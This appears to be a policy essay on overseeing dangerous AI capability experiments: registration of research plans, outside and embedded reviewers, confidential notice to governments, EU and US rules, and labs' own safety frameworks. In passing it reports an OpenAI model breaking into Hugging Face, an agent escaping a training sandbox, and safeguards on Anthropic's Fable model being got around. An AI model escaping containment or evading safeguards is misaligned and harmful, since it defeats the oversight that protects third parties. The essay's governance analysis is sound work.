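### Registering research plans

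The same problem arises in a much more ambitious scheme. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check that countries are complying with an international halt to superintelligence development. One is to have AI companies and other high-risk organisations register their research plans with an international authority, which would screen the plans for prohibited work.

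Scher expects this screening mainly to stop people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses, because a prohibited study could take place only if the authority had misclassified the plan or somebody had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. To limit delays, Scher suggests automating the screening, which could make it much faster than medical ethics review.

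But Scher warns that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Small experiments are also hard to police. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

Both doubts are most damaging to a halt, because the authority would have to decide whether a piece of research is likely to advance AI. Reviewers of a dangerous capability experiment have an easier task, because they can assume the model will be as capable as the lab fears and check whether the containment would hold. That still takes skill, but it does not require forecasting the experiment's result. The largest and most dangerous experiments also need a frontier model, which few organisations have, so they could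 happen unnoticed in fewer places.

### How outsiders advised on OpenAI's worst-case study

Outside experts have already helped to design at least one dangerous capability experiment. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, both with weights that anyone can download. Testing such a model as released is not enough, because a user can retrain it to remove its refusals or make it more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) calls this technique malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system.

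According to METR (2025), OpenAI first tried the technique on an existing model, o4-mini. It then gave METR and other outside reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from the trial. After meeting with the researchers, METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the advice changed the experiment itself. METR wanted training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added a set of protocols with deliberate errors. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one that it considered only partly addressed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in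 the company's safety policy.

So this was prior review, but the reviewers could only advise, and METR was not judging whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that improved elicitation or added evaluations, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be implemented within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations, but the final one did not.

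The reviewers were in effect checking whether the test was hard enough, and much of their advice was about how to make the model more dangerous. That was the right question for this study, because a weak attack would have given false reassurance about a release that OpenAI could not reverse. But reviewers acting for bystanders would also have asked, for example, where OpenAI would keep the fine-tuned weights, who could copy them and when it would delete them.

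OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review process lasting several weeks. That is reasonable before an irreversible release, but it would more than double the time needed for a routine evaluation that takes a few days.

Scarce expertise limits outside review less than it limits replication. OpenAI explains that few organisations outside the major labs could have run the experiment, so it asked outsiders to criticise the method instead of repeating the work. Finding a plan's weak points takes knowledge but very little computing power. Qualified people are still scarce, however. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development, and the lower figure corresponds to the frontier companies' own technical staff.

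METR did not get everything it considered urgent. It had asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. If only the lab can see a threshold, nobody else can tell whether the lab moved it after seeing the results.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) shows how much a study's result can depend on the researcher's choice of methods. The paper is about the credibility of behavioural studies on AI models, not the containment of dangerous ones. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a study of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong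 anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could have reported any of these, so Vaccaro wants researchers to commit publicly to their methods before the experiment.

A lab reporting that its model lacks a dangerous ability can similarly choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark. As a compromise, METR suggests that labs give outside reviewers the thresholds before running any evaluation that uses them. This would take little time and would protect against self-deception as well as dishonesty.

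### Outsiders inside the labs

A reviewer who works from documents depends on the lab to send them. Embedded assessors, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the lab, are meant to solve that problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them using the Hugging Face breach, which arose so early in development that no test of the finished model could have caught it. The point about timing is sound, even though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and was itself preparing to take on embedded work.

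Outside testers ordinarily get much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators tend to get days with a model when they need weeks, and limited information that they often cannot verify. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a more thorough review may begin only after the lab has reached its conclusions. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research, which was part of a risk report the company had already written.

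Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

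None of this gives the evaluators power over an experiment. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, their listed duties were to verify that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. The list did not include approving experiments. A METR employee with this kind of access may well see a plan before the test begins and object to it, as any colleague could. METR would then have something close to advance notice, but Anthropic could still run the test.

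OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* limits each assessor to an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Whether an assessor sees the plan for a dangerous test therefore depends on the scope the two sides agree on.

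These terms are still better than the earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. METR had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review under a nondisclosure agreement. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft and final papers, although it says its conclusions did not change.

The right to publish gives assessors influence, because a lab that expects a critical report has a reason to fix the problem first. This works best for habits that an assessor can observe over several months, such as poor monitoring or overdue safety checks. It is much less useful against a single bad experiment, because a report published after a model has escaped cannot undo the escape.

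### Whether the reviewers are independent

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

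The most serious criticism is that outside reviewers lack authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The gpt-oss review shows that outsiders with no authority can improve an experiment when the lab is willing to listen, but it doesn't show what happens when the lab is in a hurry and the reviewers want it to stop.

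Close social ties also weaken the statistical case for review. People who share an office and friends with lab staff are likely to share some of their blind spots, so their errors will be correlated with the lab's. Similarly, METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is likely to overlook the same things at both companies, although it may be the only organization able to compare how they handle the same danger.

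It also matters who pays the reviewers. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money or model credits. Some decline, and the company says that payment never depends on the findings. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in the technology looking safe.

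*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests several ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from an AI company. Standard contract terms would stop labs from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for alternatives to having labs pay their own auditors. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but most of these measures would constrain auditors as well as labs.

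The audits would cover internal use of models and how a company makes safety decisions, which is broader than testing a finished product. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular deep assessments, continuous monitoring, and extra reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident. Their examples don't include a planned dangerous experiment. If it were added, auditors would review the experiment before it ran, and those who already knew the company's systems could do so faster than a board unfamiliar with them.

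Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's model broke into, is one of the organisations Anthropic is talking to about evaluation, though the talks are at an early stage. A host like Hugging Face has both technical expertise and a direct interest in whether containment holds. It would be a biased reviewer, but in the opposite direction from the lab.

Labs could adapt embedded access to bring it closer to the pooled judgement that the statistics support. Before a test that could cause serious harm, assessors from two or three organisations would read the containment plan, and each would write down a risk estimate before hearing the others'. The test would go ahead only if the combined estimate met a standard set in advance, so no single assessor could approve or block it. The lab would have to commit to following the result, or a regulator would have to require it to.

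Extra reviewers bring their own risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could leak security information, carry know-how from one lab to another or, in an extreme case, misuse a model with its safeguards off. Reviewers who check only the containment plan could work without most of that access. They would need to know how the lab has isolated the network, who can access the weights and how staff would shut the test down, but they would rarely need to use the model.

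## The case for telling governments in confidence

Supporters of confidential notice want labs to tell governments because a government can have the legal power to call off a dangerous test and intelligence about which foreign service is trying to steal the model. Embedded assessors can object to a test, but they cannot order a lab to call it off, and they may not have that intelligence. A lab can also tell a government in confidence things that would be unsafe to publish because thieves and rivals could use them.

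### What a lab could report before training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks "before and during training", as appropriate. They also promised to share details that were too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. They did not specify what those details would be. Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested an answer. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Belfield lists eight things a lab could report before a frontier training run:

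| What the lab would report | Why a government would want it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and cyber agencies can plan ahead | Perhaps the public, though rivals could guess release dates |
| Expected computation, in FLOP | It shows whether the run will cross a compute threshold | Perhaps the public, though it hints at cost and performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may mean biological risk | Perhaps the public, though labs guard their data closely |
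| Expected capabilities, and any danger threshold the model may approach | Agencies can prepare for new risks | Perhaps the public, though rivals would learn from it |
| How the lab will watch for risks during training | Abilities can appear unexpectedly | The public, leaving out anything that exposes a security flaw |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing clusters | It helps rule out secret runs and protect the site | Governments only, where publication would add risk |
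| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Thieves may try to take the weights | The public learns whether security is sufficient, governments get the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | It shows whether the testing will be serious | The public |

Belfield does not settle whether labs should publish the first four items. These items are commercially sensitive, but schools, job centres and others could also benefit from the warning.

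Governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's announcement, so they had to react quickly and might overreact. With a few months' notice, a cyber agency could help defend the computing cluster against spies and saboteurs, and testers could keep staff free for the end of training.

Notice would also make a lab's risk assessment easier to check, because the figures should be consistent. Suppose a lab plans to run 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of about 10^26 operations. If the lab had reported only 10^25, which would take about three days, the government could ask what the chips would be doing for the other 27. The lab would also need to explain why it expected only modest abilities from a very large run.

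Afterwards, anyone who had seen the plan could compare it with what happened. If a lab had promised its outside testers six weeks and then gave them five days, it would have broken a specific commitment, which is easier to prove than a general failure to take testing seriously.

Belfield considers whether reporting could burden labs, create new risks or give away commercial secrets. On the burden, Belfield replies that labs already have all this information, since nobody starts a run lasting months without a plan. Labs would give information that might help an attacker only to trusted bodies. For instance, a lab could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, but tell only the government which of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND it has reached. Labs could share commercial secrets in the same way. Competition law should not prevent this, because the lab would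 be informing a government rather than a private group of competitors.

These replies are convincing for large training runs, which are few and need a lot of planning. But the eight items leave out most of what makes an elicitation study dangerous. If OpenAI had reported all eight before training the models that broke into Hugging Face, the US government would have known that powerful models were coming and who would test them, but not how OpenAI planned to isolate models with reduced safeguards. Labs could also report how they contain such models, who watches the tests and how staff would shut one down.

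### From notice to permission

Belfield had already described how notice might develop into something stronger. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the process has three stages:

1. Companies must tell the government about planned frontier training runs.
2. As models become more capable, companies must also submit a risk assessment before each run. It could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. It would cover expected capabilities, security and plans for testing, and independent assessors could comment on it.
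3. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator could not be assured that the risks were low enough, the run would not go ahead.

Governments could enforce this by letting only companies that accept oversight build up the huge stocks of advanced chips needed for a frontier run.

Belfield would decide which training runs to cover by how much computation they use, because developers know that amount in advance. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover those only after training, when someone may already be able to steal the model. A high threshold also spares small developers, because only a few companies can afford runs of that size. The case depends on more computation continuing to produce more capable models, and Belfield concedes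 that it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that.

The last stage is the hardest to defend, because a regulator can inspect a rocket before launch but has only a forecast of an untrained model's abilities. The regulator could check security much more reliably, because the buildings, staff vetting and network controls exist before the run starts. Approval limited to security would do less than Belfield imagines, but it would address theft of the weights.

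### Europe's two-week rule

The European Union already has a version of the first stage. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the computation used to train a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that it will. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". Companies must evaluate such models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company can contest the presumption in its notification, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

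A lab knows in advance whether it will pass the threshold because it can estimate the computation from two numbers. One is the model's parameters, the adjustable values inside it. The other is the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, that it will train on. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So:

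computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the threshold. The model would pass 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens, 28% of the way through the run. But the lab must choose the number of parameters before the run starts, and by then it will normally have collected the text and booked the chips too, so it has no reason to wait until the model crosses the threshold to notify anyone.

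A lab that settled its plan the day before training could meet the deadline by notifying the Commission almost two weeks into the run, and it does not have to wait for permission. The duty to notify applies to models that a company intends to place on the European market, which includes internal use essential to a product or service for others. A lab that trained a model purely for research might therefore have nothing to report.

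The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies until 2 August 2026. During that first year, its AI Office concentrated on working with companies that had signed its code of practice, and promised to assume good faith if they did not fully comply. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

### American law before an experiment

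The United States briefly had its own reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, describe their security and share the results of safety tests. The order's threshold was ten times the EU's, so a lab would have had to report the 400-billion-parameter model described above to the EU but not to the US government. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025.

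Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a lab to notify anyone before a particular experiment. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and allows 72 hours for incident reports. SB 53 comes closest to requiring advance notice, because large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models, but a lab could start and finish an elicitation study between one summary and the next.

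The main federal instrument is now Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

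Developers can also ask whether a model still "under development" is covered. This optional step is the only part of the scheme that applies before the release stage. The order prohibits using its provisions to create any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The White House finalised the resulting framework in August and planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) nevertheless reported that officials had told the largest labs they would review new models for help with biological weapons and for the ability to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework leaves out models whose weights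 anyone can download. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June, the government showed how it might treat labs that cooperate. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 after working with the government to test it, and an Anthropic source told Axios that the company had received explicit approval for the release. Three days after the release, on 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and demanded that it withdraw both Fable and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". According to the source, the government gave no further details.

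That afternoon, the Commerce Department issued a directive ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Inquirer noted that the ban covered some of the people who had built Mythos. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explains that Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone. News reports suggested that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

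The shutdown lasted nineteen days. The NSA, the Treasury and several other agencies joined the technical talks on a fix, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", a remark quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

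There may have been a good reason to withdraw Fable, but the episode makes confidential notice less attractive to labs. Anthropic had given the government access in advance and received its approval, yet three days after the release it faced an order it could not predict or at first understand. A lab that expects openness to lead to a sudden ban has a reason to delay telling the government and to share as little as possible.

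The government has also intervened before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" but welcomes it as smart and proactive. He does not name the models or say whether the government stepped in during training, during testing or just before release. Despite the Fable episode, at least three labs volunteered information to the government about their progress in cryptography, and the administration asked them to pause that work. So confidential notice can lead to action before release, although it is unclear how often it comes early enough to affect an experiment.

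Commentators disagree about how voluntary this arrangement is. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so may lose ground in competing for government contracts. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, goes further and argues that the order actually created an involuntary system of prior approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The legal forum Just Security notes that an openly mandatory scheme would need statutory authority, which the order does not invoke.

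### What a compute threshold misses

Compute thresholds work for large training runs but hardly at all for elicitation. Suppose a lab trains the 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens to remove its refusals. By the same formula, this takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original computation. If the lab instead brings out the dangerous ability with prompts and tools, it does no training.

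Europe's rule therefore gives the Commission one early warning about a model, but no further warning each time a lab does something dangerous with it. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the new provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing the safeguards would take far less.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) calls computation "a screen, not a definition of risk". De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, would keep a public threshold but add tests of dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the groups that had protested the framework's secrecy, takes a similar position. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*,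 would cover companies that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would have to state in its safety framework when it will notify the federal authorities about a dangerous capability.

Governments could extend this second approach to experiments. They would use computation to identify the few companies that need watching, and those companies would have to notify them before doing certain things, such as running a safeguards-off model with hacking tools or connecting one to the internet. A lab knows it is about to do these things as surely as it knows the size of its next training run.

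### Keeping the plans secret but not the rules

Confidential notice requires the public to trust a process it cannot see, and in the United States the public cannot see the rules either. The Trump administration reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy, the group suing to obtain the AI testing framework, but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. De Mooy adds that officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

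The rules themselves can be public. De Mooy points out that for decades the American government published the technical limits that triggered an export-control review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI, along with a maximum length for each review, written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. If a review ran past its time limit, the developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

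Most of these protections would carry over to experiments, but the timing would have to change. A 30-day review would take several times as long as many elicitation studies. For a routine test in an environment the government already knows, the lab could send a notice and start at once. For a new kind of test that might reach outside systems, granting permission by default after a few days would be risky, because an overworked official's silence would count as approval. It would make more sense for the lab to wait for an answer and for the law to set a short deadline for giving one.

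ARI's blueprint proposes a limit on the power to halt work. A senior official could order a company to stop developing or using a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under such a rule, the government could have stopped Fable on a Friday afternoon but would have had to start justifying the order in court by Monday. Before an experiment, though, nobody may have evidence of imminent harm yet, so the power would probably work better against a lab that ignores a known leak than against one planning an uncertain test.

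### Who would read the notices

A notice is useful only if someone competent reads it in time. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that it is unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as building the tests. It also warns that model details gathered in federal systems would attract attackers.

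According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI also has testing agreements with the main American labs, the latest signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The shortage of staff is a reason to keep notices short and limit them to the riskiest work, but it is a weak argument against giving notice at all, since governments can hire. Britain's AISI has built a team that runs demanding tests of its own, and ARI would give American examiners dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

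The NSA may be the natural agency to tell, but it also wants to use the models, which raises a different worry. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports the remark alongside a presidential directive for agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. By then the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

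An agency with these interests is not a neutral judge of a hacking experiment. It might approve a reckless test because it wants the result, or delay a release so that it has the capability before anyone else. Its relationship with the labs can also worsen for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models.

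Labs could, however, give a government early notice of an experiment and hand over the model later, or never. The government could use the model, but a training date and a containment plan would give it no new weapon. Executive Order 14409 also allows for limits on how the government uses any model it receives, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets such limits.

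As a further protection, labs could send the notice to a civilian body, which could ask intelligence agencies for advice. Britain does roughly this. AISI belongs to the science ministry, and it consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, when it designed its cyber ranges. In the United States, CAISI could play AISI's role, but it would need more staff and permission to publish.

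Even a well-run national office would leave some people uninformed. An agent that escapes from a test in California could break into an Australian hospital's computers, and an American agency that knew about the test might have no duty to warn anyone there. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it isn't clear whether the American framework lets labs share their models with other governments. The owners of the systems at risk would be even less likely to hear about the experiment, unless the agency was required to warn them.

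## The case for letting labs decide and report afterwards

Labs usually decide for themselves which dangerous capability experiments to run, warn nobody beforehand, and publish some of the results later. This suits the labs, but there is also a serious case for it. The first argument is that people find out a model is dangerous by testing it.

### Why asking first could make things worse

If an outside panel needs two weeks to approve a test of a newly trained model's hacking ability, staff may spend that time using a model whose abilities nobody has measured, and thieves could steal its weights. A two-week wait before the tests of Astra would have kept OpenAI's older, weaker security in place longer.

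This argument works for tests of a model that already exists but not for training runs, because postponing a run delays both the danger and what the lab would learn about it. It also assumes that the lab keeps using the model while it waits. A lab could instead suspend other use of the model until the test is over, though it would lose some working time.

Labs also run many experiments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Suppose a lab runs 300 studies on each model, counting every half-trained version and every set of tools, and a panel needs two days to review each study. The reviews would take 600 days of work in each 110-day cycle, so the lab would need six panels.

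Some tests lose their value once people know about them. If the questions reach the internet, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model will score well by remembering the answers. But a reviewer who is checking containment does not need the questions. A lab can even prove that it fixed its pass mark in advance without showing it to anyone:

1. It writes down the plan, adds a random string, and runs both through a hash function, a procedure that turns any document into a short code.
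2. It publishes the code before the test.
3. Once secrecy no longer matters, it releases the plan and the string. Anyone can recompute the code, which will not match if the lab has altered a single word.

OpenAI could have done this with the "internal pre-registered thresholds" that it would not show METR.

Each outsider who learns a secret is another person it could be stolen from, though this matters less when many people already know it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text of each risk report, which regularly describes the dangers the company's models pose. If each of them independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%, and adding six outside reviewers would raise it only to 64%. The objection is much stronger for model weights or a model with its safeguards off,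 which far fewer people can access.

Finally, a lab that waits may fall behind one that does not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

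A lab could well lose its lead by waiting months, but probably not by waiting three days before a single test. The argument also supports a rule for all labs at least as well as it supports leaving each one alone, because a delay that applies to every lab doesn't change their order. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this, and neither treats its own discretion as the best permanent arrangement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that labs agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They don't say who would check, as Constantin notes. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

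### What the labs have promised

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, staff draft a risk report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

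A full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that helps double the pace of AI progress. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive five weeks after the executives have decided.

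A hacking test could easily fall outside these requirements. The policy's four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. A model that could break into well-defended networks but could not replace Anthropic's researchers would not trigger the compulsory review. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" development decisions, but the policy contains no procedure for approving an individual elicitation study.

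OpenAI's rules reach further into development. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while the company is still developing it, whether or not it plans a release. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release. In December 2025 it also said it would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to advise its teams, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025).

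After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added rules for the experiments themselves. It now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

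OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards. This would be close to prior review if anyone outside the lab had to read the documents, but a duty to write them doesn't oblige a lab to show them to anyone.

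Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. If the danger is automated AI research, the review must also come before large-scale internal use. The company updated the framework to version 3.1 in April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. Elicitation studies supply the evidence for a safety case, so they must come before the review.

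So none of the three companies has promised to consult an outsider before running an individual dangerous experiment. They wrote these frameworks mainly to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Across the industry, METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies published as of December 2025.

### How firm the promises are

A lab can rewrite a promise it made to itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with separate lists of what it would do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the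 company's safety work, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both can be right. If a company would break a promise under pressure, the promise is worth little, and withdrawing it early may be more honest. But anyone who accepted lab discretion because of that promise now has less reason to. According to AiNews, OpenAI may likewise adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

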